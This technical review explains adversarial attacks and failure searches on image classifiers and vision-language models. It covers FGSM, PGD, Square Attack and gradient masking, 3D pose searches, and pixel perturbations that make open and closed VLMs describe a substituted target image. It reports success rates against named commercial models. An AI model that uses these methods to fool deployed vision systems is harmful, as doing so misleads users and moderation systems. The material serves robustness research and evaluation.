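# Automated search for failures in vision models, compared with gradient-based adversarial attacks

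## The parts of a failure search

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "school bus", from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge a classifier by counting its errors on a fixed set of test photographs. They can also use an automatic procedure to search for pictures it gets wrong. In one tradition, the search changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice. In the other, it changes things that vary in ordinary scenes, such as an object's position or lighting.

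A school bus can illustrate both. A good classifier correctly labels a photograph of an upright bus facing the camera. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to the pixels can change the label to "ostrich", although a person sees no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this on AlexNet, an early network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, which labelled every altered picture displayed for it in the paper as an ostrich. Changing the bus's pose can also cause errors, without any added pattern. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that classifiers which label the front view of a bus extremely well misclassify the same bus when it is flipped over.

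Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for their altered photographs. A broader definition, which fits both traditions, is an input optimised or selected so that a model gets it wrong while people still get it right. The overturned bus is also a natural failure, because the picture contains no crafted noise and a camera could plausibly record it.

### Scores, loss and gradient

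A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 of them, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier $f$ turns this list $x$ into one score for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A final step called softmax often converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The loss $L$ measures how badly the output fits the right label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. If the right label is "school bus" and the classifier gives it 98%, the loss is about 0.02; at 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Some searches instead use a margin, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, which is positive when the classifier's answer is wrong. The number a search is meant to raise is called its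 objective.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is another list of 120,000 numbers. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding number in the picture increased slightly. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the network's weights so that the loss falls, whereas a failure search keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. A tester who has the weights can compute the whole gradient with backpropagation, the standard algorithm, in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A tester without the weights can change one number at a time and watch the output, but each change requires a query, which is one run of the model on one candidate input. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) count 120,001 queries for one gradient of a 200-by-200 picture.

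### One problem, four choices

Write $z$ for the quantities that a search may vary and $R(z)$ for the picture that results. The problem is then

$$\max_{z}\; L\big(f(R(z)),\, y\big)\quad\text{subject to } R(z) \text{ still showing } y .$$

For an attack on pixels, $z$ is a pattern $\delta$ and $R(z)$ is $x+\delta$, with a limit $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ on the size of the pattern. For the bus, $z$ is six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, and $R$ is a 3D renderer, the kind of software that draws video games. In a search through a large collection of photographs, $z$ can be a photograph's entry number, and $R$ fetches that photograph.

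Published versions differ in form more than in substance. Alcorn and colleagues maximise the probability of one particular wrong label, which makes theirs a targeted search; an untargeted search accepts any wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues turned the problem inside out. They made the wrong label $l$ the constraint and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to } f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m ,$$

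where $f$ now stands for the predicted label and $m$ for the number of values in the picture. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the wrong label appeared.

Anyone who builds a failure search chooses a search space, an optimiser, a constraint, and how much access to the model to assume.

The search space, the set of values $z$ can take, determines which kinds of failure the search can find. For example, a search over faint pixel patterns can't find failures caused by an overturned bus. The dimension of the space also matters, because blind sampling works reasonably well in six dimensions but poorly in 120,000.

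The optimiser is the rule for picking the next candidate. Gradient-based search follows the derivatives of the objective. Gradient-free search only evaluates candidates and compares their scores. Examples are random search and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples candidates from a Gaussian, then shifts and reshapes the Gaussian towards the best ones. The optimiser affects which failures the tester finds and how much computation that takes, but not which failures exist. Since the loss of a neural network has many local peaks, neither kind of search is guaranteed to find the worst case, and a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe.

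The constraint is the hard part to formalize. No formula defines "still showing a school bus", so every method uses a proxy. Pixel-based methods use a norm, typically $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single number in the picture, or $L_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change. A change whose norm stays within the budget $\varepsilon$ is called a norm-bounded perturbation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that norms match human vision poorly. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large change in any of these norms, even though the difference is subtle to the eye.

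Whether a model appears robust can depend on the proxy. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports about 88% accuracy under the strongest attacks then known, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, for a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist exactly such changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model trained by the same method, but allowed any change to the background that left the digit legible, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the picture produced an error after a median of six queries. In a rendered scene, a bus remains a bus by construction, but a person may not be able to recognize it if it is right up against the camera. Both failure searches and adversarial attacks therefore need to check label validity, which is whether the picture still shows what its label says.

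The last choice is how much access the tester has to the model. White-box access means having the weights and gradients. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be the full scores or just the winning label. A gradient-based search does not always need white-box access. Mucsányi and colleagues list the pose search of Alcorn and colleagues as a white-box attack, but two of its three optimisers need only the model's scores. One of those two still follows gradients, which it estimates by nudging each pose parameter up and down. This takes few model evaluations because there are so few parameters.

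Security researchers break attacks down in much the same way, but don't treat the optimiser as a separate part. Mucsányi and colleagues specify an adversary by its goal, strategy space and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial machine learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sort attackers by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Leaving out the optimiser is sensible for a defender, who has to assume a competent opponent, but it makes it easy to attribute to the optimiser effects that come from the search space.

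### Gradients do not imply noise

Researchers have used both gradient-based and gradient-free search to find both unnatural noise and realistic failures. Gradient methods are often mistakenly associated only with noise, and gradient-free search with realistic failures, because gradients are easier to get for pixels than for 3D scenes. A neural network is differentiable with respect to its input pixels, so a white-box tester can get pixel gradients with little computation, whereas standard 3D renderers contain steps that have no usable derivative.

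Szegedy and colleagues searched pixels with a gradient-based optimiser. Square Attack also searches pixels and produces crafted noise, but it uses no gradients. Its $L_\infty$ version first covers the photograph with vertical stripes, in which each colour channel is shifted up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at random, resets the shifts inside it, and keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on every correctly labelled photograph in a sample of 1,000, after a median of 11 queries. On another network the median was one query, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the photographs.

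Random search can be stronger than gradient-based attacks on pixels. Some models have gradients that don't guide a search towards failures, a condition known as gradient masking. On one such digit classifier, with an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps, each followed by a return to within the budget) reduced accuracy to 36% after 100 random restarts, while a single run of Square Attack, a random search method, reduced it to 2.4%.

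For natural scenes, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) used CMA-ES, a gradient-free method, to vary the camera and lighting around rendered objects. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) used gradients to adjust the input of a diffusion model, which generates images from noise. The adjustment continued until a model that answers questions about images reported an object that a separate detector could not find.

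| | Pixels | Natural scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient-based** | Szegedy and colleagues: faint patterns added to photographs | Augustin and colleagues: the input of an image generator |
| **Gradient-free** | Andriushchenko and colleagues: random coloured squares within a budget | Madan and colleagues: camera and lighting in a rendered scene |

Better evidence comes from holding either the search space or the optimiser fixed and changing the other. Alcorn and colleagues kept the same space of object poses and compared optimisers, using each to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of trials, and descent along estimated gradients in 92%. A third optimiser, which took its gradients from a differentiable renderer, succeeded in only 32%, but those gradients were noisy, and Alcorn and colleagues caution against comparing that figure directly.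 All three searched for the same kind of failure, a familiar object in an odd position. Augustin and colleagues describe how the results of gradient optimisation change with the search space. Optimising pixels typically yields adversarial noise, while optimising a diffusion model's inputs can yield meaningful, natural-looking pictures. The noise comes from giving the optimiser control of individual pixels.

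### Opponents and accidents

People often describe searches over natural scenes as red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the name to the 1960s, when the US military modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The term spread to cybersecurity and then to AI, where, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), its meaning "remains fuzzy". The narrower definition requires a model of an adversary, which would exclude most work on overturned buses. A wider definition, deliberately looking for a system's failures before others encounter them, fits vision models better. Pixel attacks also count as red-teaming when a developer runs them for that purpose.

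The wider sense doesn't specify who the "others" are. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign lying on the ground. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning, but the wind can also blow it down. The camera may record the same image in both cases. However, an attacker picks the most damaging input within reach and can use it again, so one dependable failure may be enough. The wind acts independently of the model's weaknesses, so the risk depends on how often failing inputs occur.

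The two cases need different measurements. An attack success rate is the share of starting inputs for which a search finds a failure. A failure rate is the share of inputs from a stated distribution that the model gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that these rates can be very different. Random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable left 51% of them correctly classified, while optimised changes with about one-sixteenth of that standard deviation left none correctly classified.

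Attackers can also exploit accidental failures. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered input and hopes that the model will fail on it. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier. How much extra error a developer should accept depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

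Madan and colleagues study failures that need no "external malicious agent", because the camera angles and lighting are within the range the model was trained on. They call their method an adversarial search rather than an adversarial attack, because it starts from a correctly classified image and searches nearby camera and lighting settings for one where the model fails. They still report its success as an "attack rate".

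## Gradient attacks on pixels

The gradient attack on pixels comes from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied how an attacker can edit a malicious file until a malware detector no longer flags it. The detector computes a number $g(x)$ for each file $x$ and flags the file if the number is positive. The attack lowers $g(x)$ by changing the file in small steps along the negative gradient. If the edited file is farther than $d_{\max}$ from the original, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The distance represents the attacker's effort. The application also determines which edits are possible. For example, an attacker can add content to a PDF but can't feasibly remove any.

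Szegedy and colleagues published their altered photographs in the same year. They also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another, which is called transfer. A second network misclassified 20.3% of digits altered to fool one small network, but made no errors on digits with random noise about one and a half times as strong. Transfer occurred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Their optimiser was slow because it had to solve a new constrained problem for every picture.

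### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so an entry of 0.003 becomes +1 and an entry of −0.0001 becomes −1. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full budget. Small entries are treated the same as large ones because an $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so if the loss is roughly linear, the attacker should change all of them as far as the budget allows.

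For an exactly linear classifier, the method finds the worst pattern within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Attacking it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, raised the error rate to 99%. A neural network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

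Neural networks are not linear, so the best direction changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

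The procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting picture $x^0$ within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which returns any number that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from line 2 for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point.

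For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A value of 100 in the original can then range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the value to 106, a correction the one-step method can't make.

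The extra steps of PGD matter most against models that resist the one-step sign method. One network trained on PGD failures classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Networks trained only on one-step failures with a large perturbation budget had no robustness to PGD.

PGD can still stop at a local peak of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different patterns, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that there could be isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods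 rarely find.

### Why random noise misses what the gradient finds

A linear model shows how large the gradient's advantage can be. Suppose the margin in favour of a wrong label is $w\cdot x + b$, where the picture $x$ has $d$ values and the weights in $w$ all have magnitude $m$ but vary in sign. Adding a pattern $\delta$ changes the margin by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$.

The sign method sets each $\delta_i$ to $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$. Every term in the sum is then $+\varepsilon m$, and the margin rises by $\varepsilon m d$. Now let a coin toss decide whether each $\delta_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The terms have the same size as before, but about half are negative, and most of them cancel. Their average is zero. Each has variance $\varepsilon^2m^2$, and variances of independent terms add up, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$. The ratio is

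$$\frac{\varepsilon m d}{\varepsilon m \sqrt d} = \sqrt d .$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. The aligned pattern therefore moves the margin about 388 times the standard deviation of the changes caused by random patterns, although both kinds of pattern change every value by the same amount. Trying more random patterns helps very little, because the best of 3.5 million would move the margin about five standard deviations, or 1.3% as far as one gradient step.

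With unequal weights the ratio is smaller: about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and close to 1 if a single weight dominates. The curvature of real networks also makes this only a rough guide. It fits the digits experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, where random noise did less damage than optimised changes about one-sixteenth as strong. Those pictures have 784 values, so the ratio for equal weights would be $\sqrt{784}$, or 28.

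Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on noisy pictures gave little protection against the sign method. A network trained with random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise misclassified 86.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally.

The size of this advantage depends on the search space. A bus's pose has six numbers, and $\sqrt 6$ is about 2.4, so a gradient helps much less in a search over poses than in a search over pixels. This may be why random search came fairly close to estimated gradients in the pose experiments of Alcorn and colleagues. The calculation assumes that the tester draws each pixel's change blindly and independently. Square Attack does neither, which helps to explain how it succeeds without gradients.

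### When a failed attack makes a model look robust

A gradient attack can miss failures that exist within the budget. Biggio and colleagues warned that descent can stall in flat regions far from any training data, where the detector's output means little. They added a term to the objective that pulls the edited file towards known legitimate ones.

The problem later undermined many published defences. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reran the evaluations of several defences on 100 test pictures each, found why the original attacks had failed, and fixed those attacks. The table shows each defended model's accuracy under attack.

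| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Numerically unusable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Gradients that vary from run to run | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector built on adversarial attacks | Very small gradients and too few steps | 77% | 1% |

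Defensive distillation is a clear case of gradient masking. It trains a network to give outputs so close to certainty that the final softmax saturates and the computed gradient no longer guides the search. An attack can still succeed by using the network's scores before softmax, which retain the missing information. Against ensemble diversity, another defense, the attack only needed to run for 100 steps instead of 10.

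Some faults were in the attack software. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had succeeded.

They also propose checking the attack by running it again without the budget. With no limit on the change, the attack could turn the picture into a photograph of something else, so failures must exist. If it still finds none, the attack is at fault. For six more recently published defences, this unlimited attack failed on between two and ten of the ten pictures tried, so the reported accuracies may be too high. A network trained on PGD failures showed no such problem and kept 48% accuracy. However, passing the checks rules out only the known faults, and a stronger attack may still exist.

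Gradient-free search can also help check whether a gradient attack was strong enough. A white-box attack has strictly more information than a black-box one, so it should do at least as well. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, flags an evaluation as possibly flawed when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers a model's accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues caution that this check misses some flawed evaluations, because finding failures without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

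### Pixel attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, or tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's question. A tester who has the weights can send gradients back through the encoder to the pixels, just as with a classifier. A VLM has no fixed list of labels to target, so many attacks use a second picture as the target. The tester changes the first picture until the encoder's output for it resembles the output for the second, hoping that the model will describe the second picture.

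Until recently, such attacks had little success with budgets of 4/255 or less, which let each colour value move by at most four of its 255 steps. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) asked whether the models or the attacks were responsible. Their white-box attack compares each token of one picture with the token at the same position in the other. They tested it on Qwen3-VL, an open model, using 469 pairs of photographs. An attack counted as a success only if the model named the target object as the main one, confirmed that it was present, and denied that the original object was there.

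The attack met all three conditions for 8.7% of pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. On Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, the rate at 4/255 was 33.0%. At the same budget, an attack that optimised the model's text output reached only about 24% on Qwen3-VL, and a larger budget did not improve it. Another encoder attack, adapted to aim at a target, never succeeded. It made the original object fade from the model's answers but did not replace it with the target. The apparent robustness at 4/255 was therefore largely due to the weakness of earlier attacks, at least for these two models. The new attack did not converge on a third model, LLaVA-1.5, so we can infer little about that model's robustness from this result.

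The strict criterion leaves out many partial effects. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target's presence for 80.6% of pairs, often while still reporting the original object. Zhang and colleagues call one common result semantic fusion, in which the model merges both pictures into one plausible scene that a user would have little reason to suspect. After they altered a photograph of a dog to resemble one of a cat, Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph.

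Video was more vulnerable. With a budget of 1/255, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit value, complete replacement succeeded for 35.9% of 128 video pairs. The videos came from a different dataset, so the comparison with photographs is loose. The attack fed the altered frames directly to the model, without compression. A single language model judged all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

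Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, also attacked only the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in their four open models. Their perturbation budgets were much larger, from about 13/255 to 51/255. Attacks that only had to change the meaning of the description succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Attacks that had to make the model describe a randomly chosen target picture succeeded much less often, from about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision. In one example, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance.

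The Phi result seems doubtful as evidence of robustness, although Zini and colleagues interpret it that way. Quadrupling the budget did not raise the targeted success rate, but a stalled optimiser would also produce that result, and untargeted attacks fooled the same model at least 93% of the time.

#### Transfer to closed models

The weights of the leading commercial models are private, so an attacker without access to them can compute gradients on open encoders, known as surrogates, and hope that the altered picture also fools the target. Attacks made this way are usually somewhat weaker. Even when Mądry and colleagues used a separately trained copy of the same network as the surrogate, the target's accuracy after seven steps of PGD was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the target's own gradients. The gap is wider for commercial VLMs, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes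 the weaker results of direct transfer to larger differences between surrogate and target.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) identified one reason transfer attacks are inefficient in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. An earlier method, M-Attack, matched a random crop of the altered picture to a random crop of the target at each step. Two crops with 60% overlap gave gradients that pointed in almost unrelated directions. The encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the content of every patch and therefore the gradient. Averaging the gradients from several crops keeps the part they share and partly cancels the rest, much as it does with random noise in the calculation above.

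With this and several other changes, the success rate rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal by varying brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the pattern depends less on the quirks of any one encoder.

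These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results under a strict rule that requires a similarity score of 0.9. Under this rule, its own attack succeeded on only 3.3% to 12.1% of pairs across six closed models in their standard mode. Zhao and colleagues' improved attack succeeded on 2.1% to 8.0% across three closed models in their reasoning mode. These figures are not directly comparable with those Zhao and colleagues reported, because the models differ. Still, an attack that reliably moves a description towards the target may rarely produce a close match.

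### Recognisable shapes in the noise

A single adversarial pattern looks like noise to a person. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that it also contains shapes people would recognise. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked each one on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, then averaged the resulting 2,700 patterns for each photograph.

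The averages showed outlines of the photographed objects, such as a shark or a frog, often with light and dark reversed. Adding such a pattern to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. Participants who saw only the averaged pattern chose the correct one of the 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the patterns classified 56.0% of the averages correctly, but only 5.5% of the patterns from a single network.

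The shapes also contribute to the attack. Menn and colleagues split the averaged patterns into the part inside the object's outline and the part outside, and tested each on four networks. The inner part reduced average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. The outer part covered a larger area but left accuracy between 61% and 69%.

When the attack targeted a chosen wrong label, the averages sometimes added features of the new class. For example, a hen gained a larger, redder crest when the target was "cock". This worked for closely related classes. For unrelated classes, such as car and snake, different networks changed the image in different ways, and the features tended to cancel out in the average.

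These results indicate that part of each pixel attack pattern affects features that people also use. Many networks share those features, which helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. However, the shapes become clear only after averaging over hundreds of networks, which removes whatever is peculiar to each one. Much of any single pattern's effect may still come from those peculiarities.

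Outlines also appeared in averaged patterns from Square Attack and an attack that alters single pixels, neither of which uses gradients. The outlines are therefore not a product of gradient-based search.

### The dispute over pixel budgets

Gilmer and colleagues object to the rules of these tests. They argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should describe, at least roughly, one or more realistic situations in which a motivated attacker would face those rules. They call this "the bare minimum necessary", and they found no compelling example for changes that must stay imperceptible.

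Biggio and colleagues' malware study meets this demand, because malware authors are real attackers and the file format limits their edits. An $L_\infty$ budget around a photograph is harder to justify. Suppose someone wants a moderation system to overlook a picture that human viewers will still understand. The viewers never see the original, so the attacker has to keep the picture legible but has no reason to stop at 4/255. A visible sticker or a different crop might work just as well. This part of the argument also applies to newer models.

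A year before the objection, Mądry and colleagues argued for a fixed budget because it makes robustness measurable. Their approach specifies exactly which changes are allowed, then looks for the highest loss that any of them can cause. If that loss is small, no permitted change will fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. PGD cannot guarantee this, because it only shows that the highest loss is at least as high as the one it found. Two teams that use the same data and budget can also compare their models directly, which would be difficult if each team chose its own realistic attacker. Mądry and colleagues treat the budget as a stand-in for visual similarity and call for better stand-ins.

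The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Gilmer and colleagues are right that accuracy within a pixel budget is weak evidence of security, but the budget can still serve as a measure. Zhang and colleagues use it this way when they describe their $\varepsilon$ as the size of the pixel change needed to replace one picture's content with another's, not the size needed for a deployable attack. The measurement applies only to the changes the budget covers, as Gilmer and colleagues showed by altering the backgrounds of handwritten digits.

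## Searching over the poses of 3D objects

Pixel budgets also don't cover changes in an object's pose. Alcorn and colleagues searched over poses with self-driving cars in mind, after a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and hit it, killing the driver.

The researchers bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept the best 30, which were 20 vehicles and ten other things found around streets, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. Three of the six numbers that set an object's pose are angles. Yaw turns a bus as if it were rounding a corner, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tips it onto its side. The shape, surface and background stayed the same. The target was Inception-v3, a Google classifier that labels 77.45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

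A classifier might mislabel a rendered image just because it looks artificial. To check for this, Alcorn and colleagues rendered every object upright from 12 directions at three distances, and Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these ordinary views correctly. This accuracy is slightly inflated because they had kept only objects that the classifier recognised with high confidence. They also rendered 17 other objects to match 56 photographs of their real counterparts. The classifier gave the photograph and the rendering the same label in 71.43% of the pairs, so the renderings are good but imperfect substitutes for photographs.

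### Almost any random pose fails

Alcorn and colleagues then drew three million random poses of each object, one million each in bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right 3.09% of the time. Its accuracy was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus and 49.88% for the umbrella, the easiest of the 30 objects. Accuracy was low in all three lighting settings.

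The wrong answers covered 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, even though the search can't repaint an object or alter its shape. The classifier was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a typical probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 when it was right. A confidence threshold would therefore remove many errors, but also many correct answers.

The classifier also failed on poses close to ones it got right. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled poses and changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The median smallest change that caused a failure was 8.02° in pitch, 9.17° in roll and 10.31° in yaw. For sideways movement it was two pixels, and for apparent area it was 5.4%. But the starting poses were random ones that the classifier got right, and many may already have been odd, so the result doesn't show that a bus facing the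 camera squarely fails after an 8° tilt.

The transfer test used, for each object, 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. These rates are much higher than those for pixel patterns, but AlexNet also misclassifies 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so the comparison is misleading. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's wrong labels and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched those from Inception-v3.

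The result for YOLOv3 is more informative because YOLOv3 is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels them, and it learned from a different collection of photographs with 80 broader classes. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on the 13 objects it recognised well in ordinary views. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly. The failure rate ranged from 30% for a pair of jeans, for which the correct label was "person", to 99.7% for the school bus.

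These shared failures probably occur because people rarely photograph objects in such poses. Alcorn and colleagues took a sample of failing poses, looked through about 1,300 training photographs of the same class, and found nothing similar. However, adding failing poses to the training data did little to help models recognize new objects of the same classes.

Such failures also occur with real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, and for each one rendered a matching object in the same pose. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings based on photographs that looked unusual for ImageNet. It correctly classified about 45% of those based on ordinary-looking photographs, so pose was probably not the main cause of its errors on those photographs.

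### Three optimisers in the same space

Because the model misclassifies 97% of random poses, a tester who will accept any wrong label hardly needs an optimiser. Producing a specific wrong label is harder, so it is a better task for comparing the three optimisers. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues targeted the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. Each optimiser made 50 attempts at each target, with 100 steps per attempt.

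The random search first tries ten poses at each of 30 depths. It then picks the two depths that gave the target label the highest probability and samples new poses between them. Within each stage, it samples every pose independently.

The second optimiser estimates the gradient by finite differences. For each pose number $w_i$, with $L$ now the loss for the target label, it computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001 .$$

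The search then moves the pose a small step in the direction that lowers this loss. Alcorn and colleagues stored each angle as a cosine and a sine, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same angle but far apart as numbers. Each pose is therefore described by nine numbers in total.

The third optimiser gets its gradient by backpropagation through both the classifier and a differentiable renderer.

| Optimiser | Attempts that hit the target label (median) | Highest probability reached for the target (median) |
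|---|---|---|
| Constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite-difference gradients | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The comparison is based on steps rather than renderings, which favours finite differences. That method needs two renderings for each of nine numbers, or 18 per gradient and 1,800 per attempt, while random search needs one per step. With equal numbers of renderings, random search might have caught up. However, the choice of targets favoured random search, because it had already found every target label.

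The objective also has many local optima. Alcorn and colleagues mapped the classifier's answers for 15 four-wheeled vehicles while varying only pitch and roll. Correct answers formed small, isolated regions, and the classifier got all 15 vehicles wrong at 83% of the sampled poses. Following the gradient leads to the nearest local optimum, which may be a poor one, whereas a random search can jump to another part of the space. Both gradient methods therefore started from the best pose found by an initial random search, so the 92% came from random search and gradient steps combined.

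The differentiable renderer did poorly because its gradients are noisy approximations. A standard renderer gives each pixel the colour of whichever surface covers it. If the bus moves slightly, a pixel on its outline can jump from yellow to the background colour, and a jump has no usable derivative. The differentiable renderer replaces the jump with a gradual blend, which has a derivative but only approximates the original image. Splitting each pose into a chain of 50 rotations helped, but using six cameras did not, and for a model of a bald eagle it cut the success rate from 44% to 23%.

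The 32% figure is hard to compare with the others because Alcorn and colleagues had to match the lighting of the two renderers by eye and divide each object's surface into about 15 times as many triangles before the differentiable renderer could draw it well. They still believe that finite differences gave better gradients, because finite differences also did better inside the differentiable renderer in preliminary runs, though they did not publish those data. The 32% mostly reflects one early differentiable renderer and is weak evidence about exact gradients, which would take far less computation than 18 renderings per step if a renderer could supply them.

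### What the 3% includes

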